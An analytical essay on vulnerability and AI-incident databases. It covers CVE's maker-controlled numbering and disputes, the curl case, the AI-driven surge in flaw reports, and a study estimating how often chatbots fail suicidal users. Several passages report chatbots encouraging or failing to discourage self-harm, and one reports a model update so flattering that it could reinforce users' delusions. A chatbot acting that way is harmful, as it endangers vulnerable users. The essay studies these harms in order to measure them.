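1. The researcher asks Larkfield for a number, because the maker usually has the "right of first refusal".
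2. If Larkfield agrees, it must publish a record within 72 hours of making the numbered flaw public. The record has to name an affected product, describe the flaw and link to at least one public source.
3. If the flaw is already public and Larkfield refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, the decision passes to a "root", an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. If the root finds that there is a vulnerability, it must have another authority issue a number within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
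4. If the flaw is still secret and Larkfield denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. If Larkfield admits the flaw but won't number it, the researcher can ask an authority of last resort, such as MITRE.

Many makers have no numbering authority. MITRE prefers that these makers request CVE numbers themselves, but it accepts a valid request from whoever found the flaw if the maker is unwilling or can't be reached.

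### How a maker could abuse the role

Larkfield could refuse to number an embarrassing flaw, delay the number or describe a serious flaw as a minor one.

The rules make it difficult to refuse a CVE number outright. Other authorities should normally accept a maker's word that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for a maker's denial. An authority that cannot decide after a reasonable effort should issue a number.

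Larkfield can delay more easily while the flaw is secret, because the 72-hour limit on refusals applies only to public flaws. Until the flaw is public, the company only has to respond "in a timely manner". A researcher who keeps quiet to protect users therefore gives up the strongest way to hurry the company. Since August 2026, a maker loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only on terms that restrict numbering or publication. No similar rule would stop Larkfield from paying the rejected nurses to keep quiet.

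The hardest case is a flaw that Larkfield discovers on its own. Under CVE's rules, Larkfield "should" disclose the flaw if other people need to act on it, but "should" there means a recommendation. If Larkfield repaired the flaw quietly, no outsider would know there was a decision they could appeal.

The main argument for giving makers this role is that they know their own products best. An outsider may mistake an ordinary bug for a security flaw or list the wrong versions, and customers would then waste time on repairs they don't need. The system relies on appeals to deal with makers who abuse their position.

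### Appeals and the "disputed" label

Anyone may dispute a refusal, a number or the wording of a record. The parties should first try to agree, and can then appeal to a root and the organisations above it. Under the 2022 version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, each party had to document its reasons. If the evidence did not clearly prove that a vulnerability existed, an authority of last resort could still publish a record labelled "disputed". A second version took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. The current operational rules require an explanation in every disputed record.

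An appeal against a software vendor can succeed. CVE Board minutes describe a case in which one authority, acting for a researcher, challenged a vendor that was also an authority. MITRE put the two in contact, and the authority that brought the challenge published the record.

Beardsley counted how often disputes and withdrawals occur, using the year in each CVE number:

| Year in the number | Records | Disputed as of January 2026 | Withdrawn after publication | Withdrawn after a dispute |
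|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 69 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 108 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 85 | 18 |

Only about 0.3% of the 2025 records were labelled as disputed. Beardsley suggests that disputing a record may be too much trouble for most people, or that most records may be basically fine. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They also omit the refusals that matter most for the conflict of interest, because if a maker refuses to assign a number and the finder gives up, there is no record to label.

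### A contested entry: CVE-2020-19909

Makers can also be the victims of a bad record. curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and one of its options sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. The program multiplies this number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. In 2019 a researcher, Jason Lee, reported that an enormous number would overflow the computer's counter:

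- requested delay: 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years
- in milliseconds: 18,446,744,073,709,552,000
- a 64-bit counter returns to zero at: 18,446,744,073,709,551,616
- remaining delay: 384 milliseconds

curl would therefore retry almost at once. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told Lee that this was a bug but not a security problem, and the project fixed it within two days.

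On 22 August 2023 an anonymous person had the same bug published as CVE-2020-19909. Nobody notified the curl team, which heard about the entry from a user three days later. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE entries, rated the bug 9.8 out of 10. Stenberg (2023) complained in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* that other websites copied the score.

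Stenberg asked MITRE to withdraw the entry. MITRE refused because it considered the overflow a real weakness that could cause many more retries than the user requested. It added the "disputed" label and a note describing both views, according to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023).

Stenberg seems to be right about the substance. Users would have to type the absurd number themselves, and an attacker who could type commands on their computer could do far worse than shorten a delay. MITRE's choice makes more sense as a preference for keeping doubtful entries so that people can discuss them. But Stenberg suspected that MITRE had also issued the CVE number. If so, MITRE was judging an objection to its own decision, as AIID's editors would be if Larkfield complained about a title.

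Several people told Stenberg that curl's only effective defence against false entries was to become a numbering authority. It has since done so, and an outsider has disputed one of its refusals to issue an entry, according to Feedbagel's *Inside a CVE dispute*, a summary of a curl blog post. A maker with this role can block false entries about its products, but it can also reject true ones. As one reader commented under Stenberg's first post, many flaws would never have entered the catalogue if only the makers could file them.

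#### One bug, four scores

NVD's staff told Stenberg that they assume the worst case when information is missing. After he objected, they looked at public discussions of the bug and changed five of their answers, as he recounts in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023).

| Question | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network | On the same computer |
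| What access does the attacker need first? | None | Some |
| How much secret data could leak? | High impact | None |
| How much data could the attacker alter? | High impact | None |
| How badly could service suffer? | High impact | Low impact |
| Score | 9.8 | 3.3 |

A commenter on Stenberg's first post gave Amazon Linux's score for the bug as 4.0, and another reader calculated 2.4. Stenberg thought the bug deserved no score. The entry shows that a maker's objection can be accurate as well as self-interested, but one notorious case is not enough to establish how often scores differ this much.

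Experts also disagree about what kind of flaw an entry describes. NVD's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), checked a sample of the labels assigned by the security company VulnCheck. It agreed with 59.5% of them, according to NVD's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026). Some disagreements were minor, such as when NIST preferred a more specific label.

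Makers' own descriptions will probably matter more. Most new entries will arrive without a severity score from NIST, according to Tenable's *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything*. That will spare people like Stenberg some alarming mistakes but remove an independent check on makers who understate their flaws.

### Why the count doubled in 2026

By 14 November 2026, the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 entries for the year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). The total had reached 100,000 by 25 November (Jørgenrud, *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert*, 2026). At mid-year, FIRST, an association of security teams, had forecast only about 66,000 for the whole year (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). Zero Day Clock, another tracking site, showed 57,883 entries for the first eight months, so roughly 40,000 more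 appeared in the next two and a half.

Cornelißen attributes the surge to people using AI to search code for flaws. Anthropic's search programme, Glasswing, accounted for 442 entries by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total, so most of the searching must have happened elsewhere. CVE has also allowed more organisations to issue numbers, which would have raised the count somewhat even without AI.

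Better searching can double a count without any change in the software. Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden flaws, and researchers find 50 one year and, with AI tools, 100 the next. CVE then has twice as many new entries for the same code, and the program becomes safer if its maker fixes the flaws. Some of the flaws in CVE's real total are surely recently introduced, since programmers keep writing software, increasingly with AI, but the total does not separate these from older flaws. Better searching had a similar effect on AIID's count for Kosovo.

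#### How many flaws attackers use

Evidence of attacks is a better guide to harm than the number of CVE entries. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares CVE with VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In the first half of 2026, the number of new CVE entries was 45% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list rose by only 10%, to 495. These additions equalled 1.4% of the number of new CVE entries, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

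Cornelißen reports that the share of flaws exploited was still about 1.4% in November. That steady share offers limited reassurance, because the number of exploited flaws still doubles if the total doubles. Garrity's count of early attacks is more informative. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, so the rapid growth in new entries had not yet brought a similar increase in quick attacks.

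The 1.4% is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's list in six months divided by the number of entries published in the same six months. Many of the exploited flaws were published earlier, and attackers may not use the newest ones for years, so the figure also doesn't measure the share of new flaws that attackers will eventually use. Zero Day Clock avoids dividing the two numbers, partly because the growth in numbering authorities affects only one of them.

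Flaws found with AI do not seem unusually dangerous so far. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 that Garrity could identify. But attackers seem to be speeding up. The median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

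CVE also omits many flaws that somebody has found. By May 2026 Anthropic had claimed 23,019 findings, but Garrity could trace only 126 published entries to those findings. Some were probably duplicates or mistakes, and others may have been waiting for makers to check and fix them.

### False reports, then too many real ones

AI can also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards, but Stenberg ended it in January 2026 to reduce what he called "terror reporting". The project had received a great many AI-written reports that seemed plausible at first, according to JFrog's *Vulnerability or not a Vulnerability* (2026). A volunteer may need hours with the code to refute a report that a model can write in seconds.

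| Date | curl's change |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Ends rewards and moves reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub |
| 1 March 2026 | Returns to HackerOne, still without rewards |
| 26 October 2026 | Requires people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly |

Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake but did not restore the rewards. Ending rewards removes only one motive for weak reports. A developer of the program HAProxy, commenting under Stenberg's 2023 post, joked that CVE stood for "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer", because some people want an entry for their CVs. He guessed that only a quarter to a third of entries concerned security, and said that some companies filed worthless ones to advertise their products. This is one developer's impression, but it suggests that an interested party may want either more or fewer records about its own product.

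Within months, curl was instead receiving what Stenberg called a "high volume high quality flood" of reports, mostly made with AI, in his weekly email in April *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. The June release came with 18 published vulnerabilities, a record for the project, as he noted in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. Ending the rewards may have discouraged the worst reports, but the AI tools had probably improved too, and there is no evidence to separate the two effects.

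Even useful AI tools leave people with a lot of checking. In late 2025 the curl team worked through 809 possible problems that two such tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in its code. About 15% were real, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, so the team dismissed between five and six for each one it fixed.

The October change is a response to this workload. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity, and handling them in public lets more people help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read public reports, so serious flaws still go through the private channel. Stenberg adds that curl sends the details of a flaw to CVE only when it releases the fix, perhaps several weeks after the information first appears in its public code. During that time, a researcher relying on the catalogue would not know about the flaw.

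### Dependence on one funder

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE was about to expire. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract at the last moment. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that members of CVE's board had asked to see its terms and payments but received no answer.

The board members said that about 90% of the material in CVE came from voluntary contributors around the world, and that the US government was one of 470 contributors. But the government also funded the central service that the others relied on. A funder can therefore endanger a catalogue without changing any of its entries. If numbering had stopped for three months, a chart of new flaws would have shown a sudden drop that could be mistaken for an improvement in software.

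Board members set up a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the catalogue more independent. In July 2025 the foundation's *Ensuring the Longevity of the CVE Program* described funding as only part of the uncertainty. CVE has continued to grow since then, but its central structure has changed little. In August 2026 MITRE was still its secretariat, one of its top-level roots and a numbering authority of last resort. AIID depends on the Digital Safety Research Institute for substantial support, so it could face a similar interruption, and it has far fewer outside contributors able to take over.

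### Where the comparison with AI incidents fails

Stenberg and MITRE agreed on what the curl bug did but disagreed about whether it mattered. Anyone could install the old version, type the number and watch the program retry too soon. Outsiders can test most software flaws this way, so they have a good chance of proving a maker wrong.

A past harm is much harder to test. To find out whether Larkfield's software rejected the forty nurses because of their career gaps, an investigator would need the same version of the software, the hospital's settings and all the applications. Larkfield and the hospital control these, and may have replaced or deleted them. Even a perfect rerun would not show whether human recruiters would have rejected the same nurses. A chatbot can also give a different answer when asked the same question again.

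Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written attack code now commonly appears after a major software flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's researchers can expose the fakes by reading or running the code, though this takes work. An editor of an AI incident database who receives a false account of a chatbot conversation has no equally reliable way to test it.

CVE also has a more natural unit to count. Two flaws usually get separate numbers if a programmer could fix each without fixing the other, and products that share the same faulty code share one number, regardless of how many victims there are. An AI incident database has no technical test for deciding whether, for example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was one incident or thousands.

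The incentives differ too. Publishing a flaw benefits both the maker and its customers, because the maker can tell them to install the fix, but both sides rarely benefit from an account that could become evidence in a lawsuit. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse warn that security methods do not fit other kinds of incident well, and McGregor advises governments that collect AI security incidents to clearly label the data as covering security incidents.

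CVE already covers some AI products, since the authorities that assign CVE numbers are not allowed to refuse one merely because a flaw involves AI. Garrity's list for early 2026 includes 28 exploited flaws in AI systems. Attackers used two in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to break in and steal login details. But software that unfairly marks down nurses has a vulnerability in CVE's sense only if somebody can use it to breach security.

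Copying CVE's right of first refusal would therefore be risky for an AI incident database. If Larkfield refused to number a security flaw, a root could ask an expert to reproduce it, but whoever heard an appeal over its refusal to record what happened to the nurses would probably have to rely on Larkfield for the evidence.

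## Chatbots and self-harm: answering a policy question with incident data

The companies that run chatbots hold most of the evidence on whether chatbots are failing suicidal users more often, so a legislator who wants to know has much the same problem as someone judging an appeal about Larkfield. Mengesha and colleagues used public data to try to answer the question, and concluded that chatbots failed more users in 2025 than in 2024, but in a smaller share of the relevant conversations.

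### The exact question

They began by fixing the wording, which has four parts.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subject | "conversations between US users and conversational AI systems" |
| Opportunity | "users seek support regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm" |
| Risk event | "AI systems encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal ideation or self-harm" |
| Timeframe | Each calendar year, comparing 2024 with 2025 |

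Answering the question means counting conversations rather than deaths or injuries, so a bad reply counts the same whether the person then phones a friend or dies by suicide. A question about teenagers who died would be closer to what most legislators worry about, but few records would match it exactly, because most would concern adults or attempts that the person survived.

### What the databases contain

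A language model checked whether each AIID record matched the question and estimated how many failed conversations it represented. The researchers looked at American entries in AIM about chatbots or generated content that involved death, injury or psychological harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: failed conversations in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
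| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3, with a harm count of 4 |

AIID's count of failed conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, almost entirely because of two entries. One summarises an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The other covers an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Of the remaining ten entries for 2025, six are individual cases, three are safety tests in which researchers provoked bad replies, and one is a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI.

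Atherton and McGregor's current rules would probably exclude the safety tests and most of the general stories from AIID's incident count. Without these entries, AIID has two cases for 2024 and six for 2025, which is weak evidence of growth even if the database is unbiased. If such cases were equally common in both years, at least six of the eight would still fall in 2025 about one time in seven by chance.

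The researchers' procedure for reading trends from a database requires at least three matches in each year, and AIID has only two for 2024. They still describe the database counts as pointing in the same direction as their main estimate. This is true, but the counts add little support to that estimate.

### Estimating failures from usage figures

The main estimate barely uses the incident databases. It has four steps:

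1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received between 75% and 60% of the web traffic to the main chatbots, a share that fell over time. Scaling up to cover the other chatbots gives about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
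3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers apply this share to every chatbot in both years.
4. OpenAI also published how often its models gave undesirable replies in tests. From these results, the researchers assume a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The changes follow the release of GPT-5 in August and an update to it in October.

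Adding up the months gives the yearly totals:

- relevant conversations: 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, a threefold rise
- failed conversations: 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about 1.7 times
- failures per relevant conversation: 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60% in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 33% in 2025

The failure rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.56 times its 2024 level. The paper inverts the fraction, printing it as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is almost right. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while harm per use is falling. They would have called it "escalating" if harm per use had risen too.

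The yearly totals hide a turning point. Applying the same assumptions to single months, with steady growth in users during 2025, gives roughly these figures:

| Month | Relevant conversations | Assumed failure rate | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 1,070,000 | 60% | 640,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,580,000 | 8% | 130,000 |

On these assumptions, failures rose almost fivefold by July 2025 and then fell by about four-fifths in five months. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise that reverses within a single period. A legislator who read in early 2026 that failures had risen 1.7-fold might have thought the problem was still growing, when the same data implied that it had shrunk back to its size of two years earlier.

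#### How certain the result is

The researchers assume that each harm estimate is probably within a factor of two of the truth, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. A program then draws many possible values from these ranges and checks which way the trends go. It produces these weights:

- mitigating: 58.6%
- unclassifiable: 31.6%
- escalating: 9.8%

The weights are not ordinary probabilities, so the first figure is easy to misread as the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With the same inputs, the failure rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method is deliberately cautious. It classifies only the difference, roughly 68%, which it divides between "mitigating" and "escalating", and it labels the rest "unclassifiable".

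The program also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If they overestimated the number of users by 50%, harm and exposure would both be 50% too high, and the failure rate would not change. So the result is less sensitive to errors in the user numbers than one would expect from the weights, and depends mainly on whether the failure rates are right.

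### Relying on OpenAI's figures

The failure rates come from OpenAI, an interested party. It published them in October 2025, when it was already facing public accusations over the death of Adam Raine. A constant failure rate of 60% would have produced an estimate of 7.2 million failures in 2025 and no improvement per conversation. The estimate avoids the biases of AIID and AIM, but readers have to trust the company instead of the database. AIID's very large count for 2025 also depended partly on a statement by OpenAI.

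OpenAI's figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse the direction of the trend, though exaggeration by the company could substantially change the size of the improvement. If its newer models really failed in 40% of these conversations from August onwards, instead of 20% and then 8%, the failure rate for the whole of 2025 would be about 49%, still lower than in 2024. But the number of failures would be nearly 6 million rather than 4 million.

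Some of the other assumptions affect the totals more than the trend. OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm, so the 60% rate is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the true totals could be much lower than 2.4 million and 4 million. The trend would stay the same if the tests exaggerated every model's failure rate by the same proportion.

The researchers also had no figures for models before GPT-4o, and they used one failure rate for GPT-4o even though OpenAI changed the model during that time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recounts that a 2025 update made the model so flattering that it could reinforce users' delusions, and that OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers more generally that a product can keep its name while the technology behind it changes substantially.

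Using one company's figures for all chatbots is more worrying. By May 2026 Google had not published comparable data for Gemini. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, and its characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with what users say. ChatGPT could have improved the average while conversations between teenagers and companion characters became more dangerous. Long conversations are another possible gap, because models can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, and press accounts of suicides often describe thousands of messages.

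An independent auditor could check much of this by grading a random sample of real conversations. With 1,000 relevant conversations, the auditor could estimate an 8% failure rate to within about two percentage points. The main obstacle is privacy, because these are among the most sensitive conversations people have with chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot measure a harm this private, and that surveys and company data are needed.

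### How the counts reach policymakers

Most people who use incident counts do far less work on them. The best-known count appears in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The chapter's main text includes a warning that AIID's coverage favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, but the list of highlights at the front gives the same two numbers without the warning.

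Other organisations then repeated the numbers. The United Nations University (UNU) wrote that documented incidents "rose sharply". The word "documented" is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that it limits the claim to recorded incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributed the increase to "a broader presence of these systems in real-world settings". That may be partly right, but the count alone cannot show it.

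Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republished data from an earlier edition of the Index, kept a warning that totals for past years continue to change. Editors are still adding old incidents, so the most recent year in such a chart is likely to be less complete than the years before it.

Some press coverage kept the caveats. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) quoted the growth figures but also reported Atherton's view that they partly reflect greater media scrutiny of AI. Booth added that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those to AIID. The article therefore gave readers more information about the count's weaknesses than the AI Index's highlights did.

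#### MIT's tracker

Booth also used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, in which a language model reads AIID's reports and sorts the incidents by type of risk, cause and severity. This adds another step between the original event and the policymaker. The results suggested that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination had fallen in 2025, and that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022.

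The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that such patterns are only indicative and need further analysis, because AIID depends on voluntary submissions. On the project's main page, it says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study of the tracker. But on the page for individual incidents, it reports that the model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article on this.

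Even a perfect classifier could sort only the incidents that AIID has recorded. If journalists lost interest in biased hiring software after several years of similar stories, reports of discrimination would fall while the software continued to discriminate.

#### Governments and research institutes

The OECD puts the main caveat in the title of its paper on trends in AIM, which refers to incidents "reported by the media".

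CSET, the Georgetown University centre whose classification scheme AIID uses, attributes a surge in incidents to wider use of AI, and says the surge suggests that "current approaches to harm prevention may be falling short". But wider use can raise the count even while prevention improves, so the growth in the count is not good evidence that existing protections are inadequate, though CSET could still be right that they are.

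Mengesha and colleagues say that people who monitor AI harm rely on raw counts, without using standard definitions or adjusting for how much AI is used. Their sources for this include the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the UK government published in a research series.

#### Insurers

Insurers have used AIID's data to reach almost the opposite conclusion to the AI Index's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds an index of incidents from AIID's incidents involving generative and other advanced AI, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. This index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% in two years.

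Without AIID's data, the ratio still falls by about 69%. But the incident index combines very different events. When Anthropic bans an account, it may have prevented a harm, yet the ban raises the index just as a real injury would. The paper warns in its main text that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and its appendix lists the biases of each source.

It also describes public incident data as too coarse for setting premiums and recommends combining them with insurers' own claims data. It may preserve the caveats so well because insurers lose their own money when they misjudge a risk.

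#### Legislators

In Washington, advocates have mostly used the databases to argue for a better one. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group ARI, cites AIID and lists bills that would create a public database. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the limited scope and reliability of AIID and AIM make them "more suitable for public accountability than government use".

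By December 2025 several research and advocacy groups supported a national database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In July 2026 a senator introduced a bill to improve AI incident tracking, as recorded in AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026).

The existing databases contain some serious cases and give good reason to think that many others go unrecorded. That is enough to justify collecting better data, even if no one can show that harm is rising.

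### What different policy claims need

#### That a harm has happened

One well-documented record can support the claim that a kind of harm is possible. Coverage bias does not weaken this claim, because the claim does not depend on how common the harm is. For example, CSET uses AIID to show that single-purpose systems can do harm, so policies aimed only at the most powerful general models would miss some dangers.

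CSET also claims that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, but this claim needs much more evidence. A simple system may appear in many records because companies have used it for longer or because its failures are easier to notice. To compare the risks, CSET would need to know how often people use each kind of system and what share of its failures reach AIID.

A policymaker should also read the reports behind a record before citing it, because AIID does not determine whether the allegations are true. In a chatbot case, the record might establish that a person died and that the family blames the chatbot. Chat logs in a court filing could show what the chatbot wrote. It is harder to establish whether the person would have died anyway, and neither the record nor a settlement would show that.

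#### That there are at least so many cases

A lower bound requires more checking, including of dates. For example, the ACLU documented two wrongful arrests in 2024 that followed facial recognition errors. AIID had six matching records for that year, which a language model judged to cover between 15 and 71 people. At least part of the difference probably comes from records that describe several arrests at once, some from earlier years. Claiming "at least fifteen people in 2024" would therefore be risky. Claiming "at least fourteen known cases in the United States", the ACLU's total by April 2026, is much safer because someone can check each case.

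Government officials told Mengesha and colleagues that even a lower bound would help them assess risks and explain them to other departments. A lower bound can show that a problem is large enough to investigate, but a low one doesn't show that the problem is small.

#### That a harm is growing

The count of recorded cases can show a trend correctly even if a database misses nearly everything. The change in the count has two parts:

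growth in records = growth in harm × growth in the share of harm recorded

If AIID records 2% of a harm every year, the last term is 1 and the records grow at the same rate as the harm. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals when the bias and the method of measurement stay the same.

Rising media interest breaks this condition. AIID's total grew by about 55% between 2024 and 2025. An increase in the share of harms recorded from 2% to 3.1% would produce the same growth with no change in harm. Atherton believes media scrutiny contributed to the rise. The insurers' paper suggests that the share is falling, which would mean that harm is growing faster than the records. Nobody has measured the share, so we do not know which way to correct the trend.

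The data on driverless cars are better but pose a similar difficulty. US companies reported 537 crashes of automated cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 per million miles. They give "mitigating" a weight of 91% for this result, far higher than for self-harm.

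However, their calculation does not account for the federal rule change of June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report some minor crashes. The change probably explains only part of the fall. At the 2024 rate, the cars would have had about 1,760 reportable crashes in 2025, so the new rule would have had to remove about 740 reports in half a year to explain the whole fall. But a regulator measuring the improvement should count only crashes that were reportable under both versions of the rule.

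#### That one company or sector is worse than another

Comparisons between companies need the most information, because both exposure and the chance of being recorded can differ. If a database listed five self-harm cases each for Character.AI and ChatGPT, Character.AI would look far more dangerous per user, because ChatGPT had at least nineteen times as many users in late 2025. But Character.AI's users are younger and may spend longer in each conversation, and journalists may be quicker to cover a case that involves a child. A reader could not tell these explanations apart using only the ten records.

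Companies also differ in how easily a reporter can name them. Atherton told Booth that Meta is named when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, but that nobody reports which tool the scammers used to make the fake video. A ranking of companies would therefore count Meta's role in spreading a scam but omit the maker of the video tool.

Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare companies' safety unless the researcher has a defensible measure of exposure and explains the coverage bias. They say a high count may simply reflect a company's many products or how editors once applied tags. Merging two entries can also suddenly raise a company's total. They ask researchers to record when they downloaded the data, so that others can tell whether a later difference comes from new incidents or from editing.

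Comparisons between sectors or countries have the same weaknesses. A hospital regulator may publish errors that a private employer would keep secret. In that case, the sector with more records could be safer, because it has a better chance of learning from its mistakes.

### Whether biased data are better than none

Supporters of the databases can point out that AIM had an entry about a teenager's suicide and AI companions in November 2024, eleven months before OpenAI published its figures. A legislator who waited for representative data would have had almost no evidence until then. The individual cases also showed which questions to ask, such as how chatbots behave in long conversations and whether companies protect teenagers. Atherton argued to Booth that nobody can fix failures without tracking them, and that news is still among the best public sources on AI's harms.

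Demand for the data is strong too. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, 42 said they would use trustworthy estimates of how harms are changing. All eleven respondents from government and civil society gave their need to keep up with AI risks the highest possible rating. Without incident databases, these people would probably rely even more on news alerts and personal contacts, which have most of the same biases and are harder for anyone else to check.

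The opposing worry is that people trust numbers more than anecdotes. A regulator who saw reports of discrimination fall and reports of scams rise might move staff from discrimination to scams. If reports of discrimination had fallen because journalists lost interest, that move would take protection away from people harmed by discrimination. Such a regulator would also neglect slow harms such as the erosion of privacy and rights. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, told Booth that these harms add up to a great deal.

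The people who use the data may not be neutral either. Campaigners told Mengesha and colleagues that evidence of increasing harm would make their case to decision-makers much more persuasive. A company has the opposite incentive, to measure harm relative to use, which is growing fast. A campaigner could accurately cite the self-harm study to say that failures rose by two-thirds, and a company could cite it just as accurately to say that the failure rate nearly halved.

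The databases seem clearly better than nothing for deciding what to investigate, but they could be worse than nothing for dividing a budget between harms if the person using them does not know about their biases. In the self-harm case, a legislator could reasonably have used the first few records to demand conversation data from OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, without waiting to see whether the number of records was rising.
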